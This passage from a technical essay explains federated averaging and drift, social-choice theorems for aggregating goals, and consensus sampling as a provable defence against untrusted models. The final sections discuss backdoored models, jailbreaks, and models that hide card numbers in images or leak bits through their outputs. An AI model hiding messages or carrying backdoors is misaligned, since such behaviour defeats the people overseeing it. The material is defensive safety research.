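Non-convex losses can make drift worse. If both clients have the same double-well loss, their copies usually end up in the same well, because FedAvg starts them from the same point. But if client 1's loss is (x² − 1)² + 0.1x and client 2's is (x² − 1)² − 0.1x, then from any start within about 0.025 of zero, client 1 moves to the left well and client 2 to the right. If both train until they stop, their average is 0, and the next round repeats this. The total loss has a local maximum at 0, so gradient descent on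 it would move away from 0 unless it started exactly there, whereas FedAvg returns to 0. Replacing 0.1x with x in both losses widens the range of starts that lead to 0 to about 0.27 on either side.

### How many rounds FedAvg needs

Karimireddy and colleagues prove how fast FedAvg converges if the clients' gradients don't differ too much. Writing f for the average of the clients' losses, they assume that for all parameters x

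average of ‖∇fᵢ(x)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇f(x)‖²

where ∇ means gradient and ‖ ‖ means length. At a stationary point of f the last term is zero, so G bounds how far the clients still disagree there. In the two-client example, G² = 2.5 and B² = 2 satisfy the condition.

For smooth non-convex losses, the number of rounds needed to bring the expected squared length of the gradient below ε is then, leaving out constants, at most

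σ²/(sKε²) + (1 − s/n) G²/(sε²) + G/ε^(3/2) + B²/ε

where s is the number of clients that take part in each round, out of n.

The first term comes from computing gradients on random batches of data, with variance σ². More clients and more local steps both average this noise out. The second comes from choosing clients at random and vanishes if all of them take part. More local steps don't reduce it. The third comes from drift and remains even with exact gradients and every client taking part. The last is the term for ordinary gradient descent, multiplied by B². Reducing ε by a factor of 100 multiplies the last term by 100 and the drift term by 1,000.

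This is consistent with the example, in which FedAvg with ten local steps stopped at the wrong point, because the theorem requires a smaller local learning rate. We choose the rate to suit ε, and it must shrink as K grows. For the two clients with K = 10, it can be at most about 0.0004, less than a hundredth of the 0.05 used in the example.

For strongly convex losses, Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that some slowdown is unavoidable. If every client takes at least two local steps, there are losses for which FedAvg's excess loss after R rounds is at least a constant times

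G²/(μR²)

where μ is the minimum curvature. This holds even with exact gradients and all clients present. Ten times as many rounds reduce this bound by a factor of 100. Gradient descent on the same losses shrinks its error by a constant factor in every round, which is eventually much faster. The result concerns the worst case, however, and the paper has no such lower bound for non-convex losses.

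### Correcting the drift

SCAFFOLD, the method that gives the paper its name, changes the local step. Each client stores an estimate cᵢ of its own gradient, the server stores the average c, and the client steps along

gradient of fᵢ at the local copy − cᵢ + c

The two corrections replace the client's usual direction with the group's. At the joint optimum, client 1's gradient is 0.909 and client 2's is −0.909, so c is zero and each client's cᵢ cancels its own gradient. Neither copy moves, whatever K is. The proof needs no bound on how much the clients differ. Its non-convex rate, again leaving out constants, is

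σ²/(sKε²) + (n/s)^(2/3)/ε

so both G and B have disappeared. The price is that every client must keep its cᵢ between rounds.

Karimireddy and colleagues compared the methods on images of handwritten characters divided among 100 clients. The table shows how many rounds it took to train a simple convex classifier to 50% accuracy. In the two local methods, 20 clients took part in each round.

| | Data sorted by character | 10% of data shuffled |
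|---|---|---|
| One gradient step per round | 317 | 365 |
| FedAvg, 1 pass over local data | 258 | 74 |
| FedAvg, 20 passes | over 1,000 | 18 |
| SCAFFOLD, 1 pass | 77 | 62 |
| SCAFFOLD, 20 passes | 266 | 11 |

Because of drift, long local training did not help on fully sorted data, but it helped a lot when a tenth of the data was shuffled. The gap between SCAFFOLD and FedAvg was smaller for a two-layer neural network on the sorted data, with accuracies of 0.801 and 0.787 after 1,000 rounds. The researchers describe the neural-network results as preliminary.

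Jiang and colleagues object that SCAFFOLD is guaranteed to converge only with much smaller steps than gradient descent, so in general it doesn't reduce the number of rounds. The two-client example has this problem. Suppose each cᵢ is client i's gradient at the current z. With a learning rate of 0.05 and K = 10, each round shrinks the distance to 0.909 to 38% of its previous value. With K = 20, the distance grows by 4% per round, so the method diverges.

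To fix this, they combine the correction with a penalty on distance from z. The number of rounds then depends on how much the clients' curvatures differ, whereas for gradient descent it depends on the curvature itself. On synthetic data with curvature at least 20 times the differences between clients, two methods of this kind needed about one-twentieth as many rounds as gradient descent. The result extends to non-convex losses, but there too it guarantees only a small gradient.

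### Whether drift matters on realistic data

An objection to the whole worry about drift also depends on curvature. If client 1's loss is changed to 5x², both clients have curvature 10 and the joint optimum is 0.5. The clients' gradients there are 5 and −5, much further apart than before, so the problem is harder by the measure G. Yet FedAvg settles exactly at the optimum for every K, because the two clients drift equally far in opposite directions and averaging cancels the drift.

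Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, propose measuring what is left after this cancellation. Their measure, the average drift at optimum, is how far the average moves per unit of local training when every client starts at the joint optimum and takes its local steps. In the original example with K = 10, one round takes the shared value from 0.909 to 0.772, so the drift is substantial.

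The clients' average drift was close to zero on two realistic tasks, recognising handwritten characters and predicting the next word in posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Earlier proofs bounded this average using the size of the individual clients' drifts, which grew with the number of local steps while the average hardly changed. At two points during FedAvg training on the characters, the bound was about ten times the true average. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which SCAFFOLD and FedAvg performed about equally well on many realistic datasets.

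Their explanation is that clients may see different inputs but share the relationship between inputs and correct answers. For linear models, they prove that if every client's answers follow one true rule plus independent noise, the average drift tends to zero as the number of clients grows, however noisy the individual clients are. For any smooth, strongly convex losses, they prove that differences between clients affect FedAvg's final error only through this average drift. If it is zero, FedAvg converges as fast as it would with identical data.

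I find this a convincing explanation of why FedAvg often works on phones, but it covers less than the title suggests. The proofs require strongly convex losses, which neural networks don't have. The measurements on networks used an approximate optimum found by ordinary training, and a network may have many others. Cancellation also depends on having many clients with unrelated errors and one true rule. Two or three clients that need different answers to the same input don't meet those conditions. Wang and colleagues suggest training personalised models when the average drift is large.

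### Outer optimisers

Several recent methods for training language models on separate clusters of chips treat the average of the copies as a suggested direction, and a second optimiser on the server decides how far to follow it. In the simplest version,

new z = z + ν × (average of the copies − z)

where ν is the outer learning rate. Setting ν = 1 gives FedAvg. DiLoCo, a method of this family, also uses momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next.

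Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, bound the excess loss after R rounds, for a convex loss and clients that all sample from the same data. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

D²/(ηνRK) + ησ² max(1, ν)/n + Lη²σ²K

where D is the distance from the start to the optimum, η the local learning rate and L the largest curvature. The first term shrinks as the copies travel further in total. The second is sampling noise, averaged over n clients. The third is a form of drift that arises even with identical data, because the clients draw different random batches. The bound holds only if ηL(1 + max(ν − 1, 0)K) is at most 1/4, which limits how large the two rates can be together.

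An outer rate above 1 can therefore make up for a local rate that is too small, but not for one so large that local training diverges. Khaled and colleagues also prove that Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current point, makes the drift term shrink faster as the number of rounds grows.

In *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers*, Agarwala (2026) calculates the expected loss for linear regression with many parameters. With a single worker, an outer rate above 1 can beat ordinary gradient descent on random batches, even at the latter's best learning rate. Splitting the same total batch among more workers adds noise, so training separate copies doesn't increase this gain. With R workers, dividing the local rate by √R and multiplying the outer rate by √R roughly compensates for the added noise. A small network trained on handwritten digits behaved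 similarly.

Both analyses assume that the workers draw on the same data, which is reasonable when one company divides its own training run among several sites. This assumption excludes the problem in the two-client example, where the clients' data differ. FedAvg stops in that example when the average of the copies equals z, because the outer update is then zero for every ν. With K = 10 and a local rate of 0.05, the outer rate affects whether and how fast z approaches 0.713, but it can't move the resting point to 0.909. A larger outer rate can help indirectly by offsetting the slower progress of smaller local steps, which bring the resting point closer to 0.909. At a local rate of 0.005, the resting point is 0.891, and an outer rate of 4 closes 90% of the gap to it per round, compared with 23% at an outer rate of 1.

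### Convergence, quality and safety

For non-convex losses, the theorems guarantee only that the gradient gets close to zero. They don't bound how much worse the final loss is than the best possible one. In practice, random noise often moves training away from points that aren't local minima, but a local minimum can still have a higher loss than the best possible one.

Reaching the optimum only minimises the total of the losses that the clients supplied. If client 2 multiplied its loss by ten, the joint optimum would move from 0.909 to 0.990, and ADMM would find the new point just as reliably. If a client's data reward harmful behaviour, the method optimises partly for that behaviour. If the harm appears only on inputs that no client's data include, the total loss doesn't reflect it. The proofs also assume that every client follows the procedure, so they don't cover a Byzantine contributor,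 which may send anything.

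## Proofs about combining models that have different goals

Consensus training minimises the sum of the contributors' losses. This is just a way to use all their data if they share a goal, but if their goals differ, some of the client drift reflects a real disagreement, and summing the losses determines how much each goal counts. For example, one company might want a model that answers as many medical questions as possible, while another wants one that sends patients to a doctor whenever it is unsure. Even if each company supplied a flawless model, many questions would have no answer that is best for both.

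The combined model's single output can be a fixed answer, a random draw from several answers, or an action chosen by a policy, which is a rule for picking actions based on what the model has observed so far. Which combinations count as good depends partly on whether the model can draw answers at random.

### Pareto-optimality and weighted sums

An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option serves one goal better without serving another worse. This is a weak requirement. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that a policy can be Pareto-optimal even if it maximises one party's utility (a number for how well an outcome serves that party's goal) and ignores the other's.

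The usual way to choose among Pareto-optimal options is a weighted sum of the goals:

W = λ₁U₁ + λ₂U₂ + … + λₙUₙ

If all the weights are positive, the option with the highest weighted sum of utilities, W, is always Pareto-optimal, because any change that helped one party without hurting the others would raise W. This doesn't explain why we should add utilities rather than multiply them or maximise the smallest one.

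### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. As Mongin and Pivato (2018) state it in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, his aggregation theorem has three premises:

1. Each party's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so the party always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of some utility function.
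2. The combined preferences obey the same axioms.
3. If every party is indifferent between two lotteries, they rank equally in the combined preferences. If at least one party prefers the first lottery and none prefers the second, the first ranks higher.

It follows that the combined value of every lottery is a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, with positive weights, plus a constant.

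Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) give a short proof in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Take two parties and scale each one's utility so that its worst outcome is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. Let W(a, s) be the combined value of an outcome worth a to the first party and s to the second, with W(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses. One gives (a, s) on heads and (0, 0) on tails, and the other gives (a, 0) on heads and (0, s) on tails. The first party expects a/2 from either toss and the second expects s/2, so by premise 3 the tosses are equally good. By premise 2, the value of a toss is the average value of its two outcomes. Therefore

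W(a, s) = W(a, 0) + W(0, s)

The first party is also indifferent between (a, 0) for certain and a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability a and (0, 0) otherwise. The second party gets 0 either way, so W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). The same argument works for s, so W is a weighted sum.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk attribute the additive form mainly to expected utility theory. Multiplying utilities instead of adding them violates premise 2 or premise 3. If we multiply the two utilities of each outcome and then average, a fair coin toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) scores 0.5 and one between (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores 0. This violates premise 3, because both parties expect 0.5 from either toss. If we average first and then multiply, the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each score 0 but a toss between them scores 0.25, which violates premise 2. Anyone who accepts premise 1 but rejects a weighted sum has to give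 up premise 2 or premise 3.

The proof also assumes that outcomes such as (a, 0) and (0, s) exist. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi relied on this assumption for decades before stating it. Other proofs do without it, but then the weights may not be unique. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the Pareto premise is violated only slightly, the rule is still close to a weighted sum.

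The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling a party's utilities and halving its weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so a weight means little without a way to compare one party's utility with another's. The same problem arose in the previous section, where a client could move the joint optimum by multiplying its loss by ten. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights, but from stronger premises than Harsanyi's.

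Amartya Sen, another economist, objected that the utilities in the theorem only describe choices between lotteries and may not measure how much anyone benefits. Suppose utility is the square root of the benefit. Giving two people a benefit of 5 each then produces a total utility of 4.47, while giving one person 10 and the other nothing produces 3.16, although the total benefit is 10 in both cases. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" never referred to one precise quantity, so Harsanyi was free to measure it by choices between lotteries. Her reply leaves a practical problem for trained models, because a reward score may rank single outputs correctly but rank gambles between them wrongly. The theorem then gives no support for adding that score to another.

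### Options that no weighted sum selects

Maximizing a weighted sum of the goals can miss compromises between them. The table shows three options and a coin toss between the first two. Goal 1 has weight λ and goal 2 has weight 1 − λ.

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Weighted sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1 | 0 | λ | 0 |
| Second option | 0 | 1 | 1 − λ | 0 |
| Third option | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
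| Coin toss between the first two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If only the three fixed options are available, all three are Pareto-optimal. But no weighting selects the third, because either λ or 1 − λ is at least 0.5, so one of the other two always scores higher. The Nash product, from John Nash's bargaining theory, does select the third. It multiplies together each party's gain over what that party would get without an agreement, which is 0 here. If the third option were worth 0.6 to each goal, a weighted sum would select it for any λ between 0.4 and 0.6. Weighted sums therefore fail only for compromises that are worse for both goals than some mixture of the extremes.

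Once coin tosses are allowed, the third option is no longer Pareto-optimal, because the toss is better for both goals in expectation. Critch proves that when policies can be chosen at random, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. His definition rejects a policy only if another is better for both parties. The proof plots each policy as a point, with one party's expected utility on each axis. Mixing two policies gives every point on the line between them, so the set of achievable points has no dents. Every point on its upper edge is therefore the farthest in some direction, and the weights give that direction.

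Even so, a weighted sum can't pick out the coin toss as the best choice. At λ = 0.5, the first option, the second and every mixture of them tie at 0.5, and at any other λ one of the two options scores highest. Critch lists this among the limits of his result and suggests adjusting the utilities slightly so that the edge becomes curved. The Nash product selects the coin toss, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half.

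### Choosing a model at random

The same argument gives a guarantee for combining models. Suppose we pick model i with probability λᵢ and let it handle the whole task. For any goal at all,

expected value = λ₁ × (value of model 1) + … + λₙ × (value of model n)

This guarantee holds for any architectures and losses, convex or not. The method needs no access to weights or probabilities, and it runs only one model per task. Averaging parameters has no such guarantee, as the earlier example of two networks with swapped hidden units showed. Experiments that interpolate between models trained on different rewards show how often averaging works anyway.

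If models are combined by picking one at random, the same pick has to apply to the whole task. Suppose a task has two steps and succeeds only if both steps follow the same plan, A or B. A model that always follows A will always succeed, as will one that always follows B. Picking one of these models at random for the whole task also always succeeds, but picking again at each step fails half the time. Critch's proof likewise assumes a single draw at the start. For language models, a single draw is equivalent to averaging the models' probabilities for whole texts.

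### Fairness before and after the toss

A guarantee about expected value does not cover how utility is distributed after the coin lands. The toss in the table is worth 0.5 to each party beforehand, but afterwards one party always has 1 and the other 0. Someone who cares about the final distribution may prefer the third option, which gives each party 0.4. For example, the sum of the square roots of the final utilities is 1.26 for the third option and 1 for either result of the toss. This preference violates premise 3, because both parties would rather have the toss.

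Fairness can also be a reason to prefer the toss. Mongin and Pivato describe an objection that Peter Diamond raised against Harsanyi in 1967. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is the same whether the first party gets 1 for certain or a fair coin decides which party gets it. Diamond preferred the toss because it gives the second party a chance, and he concluded that combined preferences should not have to obey expected utility theory, which means giving up premise 2.

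Some rules are meant to address both concerns. Mongin and Pivato describe one that scores each lottery by the lowest of several weighted averages, each with different weights on parties and states. In their example, a coin toss that gives either both parties 1 or both parties 0 scores 0.5, a toss for a single prize scores 0.4, and always giving the prize to the same party scores 0.3. Giving each party 0.4 also scores 0.4, tying with the toss for the prize. Other weights would break the tie, but Mongin and Pivato note that it isn't clear how to choose the weights.

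The objection matters less when the toss is repeated many times. If a service picks a model at random for each of a million small requests, and the value of the answers adds up, each goal gets very nearly its expected share. This averaging doesn't happen when there is only a single high-stakes decision.

### When the parties hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem takes the probabilities as given and the same for everyone. Critch asks what happens when people disagree about them. His motivating example is two nations deciding whether to build a powerful AI system together. If the terms are unattractive, each may build its own and race the other.

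In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see it as red and Bob is 90% sure that it will see it as green. One policy gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. By their own beliefs, Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from splitting the cake.

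A robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake can't follow this policy. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it all to Bob if Alice's weight is below one third, splits it if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives it all to Alice if her weight is above two thirds. Critch also checks the borderline weights, where two divisions tie, and finds that they don't allow the policy either.

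The weights have to change with what the robot sees. Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy evaluates each party's utility by that party's own beliefs and gives party i a weight proportional to

wᵢ × (probability that party i gave to the observations so far)

where wᵢ is the party's starting weight and the probability takes the robot's own past actions as given. If Alice and Bob start at 0.5 each and the robot sees red, their weights become 0.45 and 0.05, a ratio of nine to one. The whole cake then goes to Alice. If each had been only 60% sure, the ratio would be three to two and the robot would split the cake. When the parties share the same beliefs, their weights never move, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's.

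Averaging whole-text probabilities uses the same arithmetic. After several tokens, each model's weight is proportional to its starting weight times the probability it gave to the text so far. In an ordinary ensemble, a model that predicts well therefore gets more influence over later predictions. In Critch's setting, a party that predicts well also gets more influence for its goals, although accurate predictions don't make those goals better.

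The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has evidence that Alice lacks, she should learn from it before she bets. A party may also gain by misreporting its beliefs or utilities, a problem Critch leaves open. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restates the result for several parties, again assuming that they still disagree after learning each other's beliefs.

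A more basic objection is that Alice and Bob agree to the policy for incompatible reasons. If the true chance of red is p, Alice's true expected payoff is 30p and Bob's is 30(1 − p), a total of 30, whereas splitting gives a total of 40. If p is between one third and two thirds, the bet leaves both of them worse off on average than a split. Mongin and Pivato call such cases spurious unanimity and doubt that a combined decision should respect them. But they also cite an argument against judging only by final outcomes, which is that a final outcome in one description is still an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one.

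### Combining beliefs and utilities at the same time

Mongin proved in 1995 that a combined agent usually can't have one set of beliefs and one utility function that are both built from the parties' own. He used Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which an agent's preferences determine both its beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and its utilities. Suppose two parties and the combined agent all satisfy Savage's axioms, the Pareto premise holds, and the parties agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prospects. Then, if the parties have different utilities, they must have identical beliefs.

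The cake example shows why. As in Harsanyi's proof, the Pareto premise makes the combined value a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. With equal weights, Alice's utility counts nine times as much as Bob's if the cake is red, because she gives red nine times the probability that Bob does, and his counts nine times as much as hers if the cake is green. The combined agent would therefore need different utility functions for red and green, but Savage's axioms require the same function in every state. Critch's shifting weights avoid the contradiction by letting the combined utility depend on the state.

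Hylland and Zeckhauser had already proved a similar impossibility result in 1979, using axioms from voting theory instead. The conflict disappears if the parties have the same beliefs, which gives Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities, or the same utilities, which gives a weighted average of beliefs (the arithmetic pool).

In 2004, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto premise only to prospects that depend on events to which all parties give the same probabilities. The premise then no longer covers Alice's and Bob's bet, and the combined agent can add utilities and average beliefs separately. Mongin and Pivato show that even the restricted premise can go wrong when the parties have private evidence. Suppose two parties both start with probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 for three states. One then learns that the third state is false, and the other learns that the first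 is false.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First party | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Second party | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Arithmetic pool | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Geometric pool | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Together, their evidence proves that state 2 is true, but the arithmetic pool gives it only 4% probability. The geometric pool gets this case right because it rules out any state to which one party assigns zero probability, but it would do so even if that zero were a mistake.

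### Rules that use only rankings

Utilities are often unavailable, and people then combine rankings, for example by having several models put candidate answers in order. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from 1951, covers rules that turn such rankings of three or more options into one. Arrow asked for a rule under which

- if every voter ranks A above B, so does the combined ranking,
- the combined order of A and B depends only on how the voters order A and B, and not on where they put C,
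- no single voter's ranking always prevails.

He proved that no rule meets these conditions for every possible set of rankings. Majority voting on each pair of options fails because it may not produce a ranking. If three models rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, is about rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, either one voter always decides the winner or some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting its ranking. Suppose three voters have different favourites among A, B and C, the option with the most votes wins, and ties go to the first letter. If all three vote honestly, A wins. If the voter who likes C best likes A least, it can get a better result by voting for B, which then wins. The company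 that supplies a model might have a reason to make it vote this way, even if the model itself has none.

Both theorems apply to merging ranked lists, and the second also applies to a vote among three or more answers, since a vote names the top of a ranking. Neither applies to yes-or-no votes. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averaged probabilities or weighted sums of utilities, which use how strongly each party prefers something, or averaged parameters, which involve no rankings. Numerical scores still leave parties an incentive to exaggerate. Gibbard proved a broader theorem that covers any rule that doesn't involve chance, including rules that use scores.

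Picking one contributor at random, with fixed probabilities, and adopting its favourite option does remove the incentive to misreport. A contributor's report matters only if that contributor is picked, and then an honest report secures the option it most prefers.

### Social choice in alignment

The same questions come up when one model learns from many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs, developers train a scoring function on those judgments, and further training pushes the model toward high scores. Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should use social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to decide whose feedback to collect, what kind to ask for and how to combine it. They raise the same issue for constitutional AI, where a model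 gives feedback according to a set of written principles and someone has to turn many people's views into that one set. They acknowledge the concern that inconsistent feedback from diverse people could make a system behave inconsistently.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys results showing when alignment methods provably violate social choice axioms. It also cautions that classical social choice theory alone misses distinctive features of learning from feedback.

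The voting cycle above shows one way that a single scoring function can lose information. If three equal groups of people hold those rankings, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. No single score per answer can reproduce this, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The usual method of fitting scores to such comparisons gives all three answers the same score. Equal scores may fairly summarize a three-way tie, but they would also result if nobody preferred any answer to another.

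## Proofs of safety when some of the models cannot be trusted

If one of three models always produces harmful output and the other two never do, picking a model at random produces harmful output a third of the time, and so does averaging the probabilities they assign to whole texts. A geometric pool would rule out the harmful outputs, but the unsafe model could also rule out all the safe ones by giving them zero probability.

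Several proofs set an upper limit on the damage an unsafe contributor can do, even if nobody knows which contributor is unsafe. Some apply to finished models and others to training, and all require that enough contributors are safe.

### Consensus sampling

A picture can carry a hidden message (steganography), and a long program can contain a planted security hole. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) cites proofs that no inspection of the output can reliably detect some of these harms. The models' probabilities can still reveal the harm, because a model that hides a message in a picture gives that exact picture a much higher probability than an honest model would.

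Their algorithm takes k models, a number s of models assumed to be safe, and a number of rounds R. For a given prompt, each round has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Return y with probability (average of the s smallest of these) / (average of all k).

If the algorithm returns nothing in R rounds, it abstains. It works with any architecture, but it needs each model's probability for a whole output.

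Suppose there are three possible outputs, A, B and C, of which only C is unsafe. Models 1 and 2 are safe in the sense that they rarely produce C, while model 3 usually does. With s = 2:

| | A | B | C (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Model 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Average of all three | 0.383 | 0.310 | 0.307 |
| Average of the two smallest | 0.275 | 0.220 | 0.010 |
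| Chance of accepting it once drawn | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

The plain mixture of the three models is unsafe 31% of the time. Consensus sampling draws the unsafe output, C, just as often but rejects it 97% of the time. The chance that a round returns a given output is the chance of drawing it times the chance of accepting it. This product equals the average of the two smallest probabilities that the models assign to that output. Added up over all outputs, these averages come to 0.505, so a round fails with probability 0.495.

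| Rounds R | Abstains | Returns C | Proven limit on returning C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 2 | 24.5% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 1.9% | 5% |
| 20 | almost never | 2.0% | 20% |

### Why the risk stays bounded

The combined system's risk, meaning its probability of producing an unsafe output, is provably at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In one round, the chance of returning a given output y is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give to y. Over R rounds, the chance is at most R times that average. The average of the s smallest probabilities can't exceed the average of the probabilities that the s safest models give to y, so adding up the chances over all unsafe outputs gives the limit.

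The proof doesn't depend on which outputs count as unsafe, so the limit holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs at once. The limit also holds regardless of what the other k − s models do. In the example, model 3 can't raise the chance of returning C in one round above 0.01, whatever probabilities it gives.

The limit grows with R, but the actual risk levels off. It is never more than 1/Z times that of the safest models, where Z is the chance that a round returns something. In the example, Z is 0.505, so with unlimited rounds the algorithm returns C with probability 0.01/0.505, or about 2%. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method that always answers can guarantee a smaller factor than 1/Z if any s of the models might be the safe ones. They also prove that no other method can achieve a smaller worst-case factor at the algorithm's abstention rate, or the same factor with less abstention.

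A second proof limits how much information an unsafe model can leak. The algorithm is equivalent to drawing R outputs from the safe models alone, then letting the unsafe models influence only which one to return or whether to abstain. A choice among these R + 1 possibilities can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With five rounds (R = 5), this is about 2.6 bits per answer, compared with the 67 bits needed for a 20-digit card number. But the limit applies to each answer separately, so an attacker might be able to leak the number over a few dozen answers.

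### Abstention and overlap

An algorithm that always abstains is perfectly safe but useless. Whether consensus sampling gives answers depends on how much the safe models overlap. This overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability that any safe model gives that output. For models 1 and 2, it is 0.50 + 0.39 + 0.01 = 0.90.

If more than half of the models are safe, Z is at least the overlap divided by s. With three models, only one is untrusted, so the second smallest probability for an output is never below the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities. The average of the two smallest is therefore at least half of that smaller safe probability, and summing over all outputs gives half the overlap. In the example, Z is therefore at least 0.45, so the probability that the method abstains in all five rounds is at most 0.55⁵, or about 5%. Model 3 could bring Z down to 0.45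 by putting all its probability on a fourth output that the safe models never produce.

The risk limit doesn't require a majority of the models to be safe. With s = 1, a single safe model is enough to keep the risk low, but any other model can force the algorithm to abstain every time by assigning zero probability to everything the safe model might produce. Setting s too high is more dangerous, because with s = 3 the acceptance probability is always one and the algorithm is the same as the plain mixture.

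Low overlap between the safe models is the main obstacle for long texts. Suppose two safe models differ only in how often they choose a certain comma, one half the time and the other 60% of the time. Their overlap on one such choice is 0.9. After 100 independent choices it is about 0.31, and after 1,000 it is about 0.001. At that last level, with an uncooperative third model, bringing abstention down to 10% would take over 3,000 rounds. Kalai and colleagues point out that the differences need not accumulate this way, because a good language model tends to continue whatever convention the text already follows. Still, they call low overlap a crucial limitation.

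The paper suggests ways to increase the overlap but does not test them. For example, several large models could write short hints, which a small trusted model would use to write the answer. Tasks with tightly constrained answers, such as giving a chemical formula, may already have enough overlap.

### Which harms the guarantee suits

Multiplying a one-in-a-billion risk by five or ten matters little. Kalai (2025), in a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, contrasts this with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. If jailbreaks succeed against today's models about 5% of the time, a limit of ten times that rate is worthless. The method suits harms that a sound model would almost never cause by accident, such as hidden messages and planted security holes.

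Consensus sampling is also well suited to defending against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the prompt sets off. To get a backdoor past it, an attacker has to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the models. The proof doesn't require the models to fail independently, but it gives no protection against a fault that more than k − s of them share. Some jailbreaks work on models from many developers, so they can defeat all the models at once.

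The limits also apply only to one prompt at a time and to outputs that are harmful by themselves. They don't cover harm that builds up over a conversation.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 picture prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", using the open image model Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of this model. The third used the same model but hid a made-up card number in each picture, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 pictures this source made. With s = 2, consensus sampling never returned one of these pictures. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

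The researchers present this as a sanity check, and the set-up was about as favourable as possible. Both safe sources were the same model, so their overlap was perfect. The unsafe source gave probability one to its own picture and zero to every other, which made its pictures as easy as possible to reject. Z is therefore 0.5, and the theory predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The observed rates fit these predictions, given only 30 prompts. The test confirms that the algorithm does what the proof requires, but it can't show how often separately trained models would overlap or how well a subtler attacker would do. Seeing no unsafe pictures in 30 trials is also compatible with a true rate of unsafe pictures of up to 12%, even in this set-up.

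### The copyright guarantee it grew out of

The idea of trusting only what several models would produce comes from work on copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to train on copyrighted works without reproducing them. They call a model k-near access-free (k here is a number of bits, not of models) if, for every copyrighted work, every prompt and every output y,

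p(y) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(y)

where safe(y) is the probability that a model trained without that work gives to y. If a model that never saw a poem has almost no chance of writing it, then a near access-free model has little chance of writing it too, as long as k is small.

To build such a model, they split the training data into two parts so that each copyrighted work is in only one of them, and train one model on each part. The combined model uses the smaller of the two probabilities, rescaled:

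p(y) = min(q₁(y), q₂(y)) / Z

Z is the overlap between the two models' distributions. For any work, one of the two models never saw it, and the combined model's probability p(y) is at most 1/Z times that model's probability. Suppose each model recites a different memorised text half the time and the two models otherwise write the same things. The smaller of the two probabilities for each memorised text is zero, so the combined model never recites either text. Apart from the rescaling, this is consensus sampling with k = 2 and s = 1, where each model is untrusted for the works it was trained on. If a work appears in up to m training examples, splitting the training data into m + 1 parts is enough to leave at least one model that never saw it.

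Vyas and colleagues tried a related method, which rejects any output to which the full model assigns a far higher probability than one of the split models does. They added many copies of two pictures to a standard set of small images, so that the copies made up about 2% of the data. A model trained on all of the data reproduced both pictures. After filtering, none of 2,000 samples reproduced either one, and the filter removed only 3.5% of the model's outputs.

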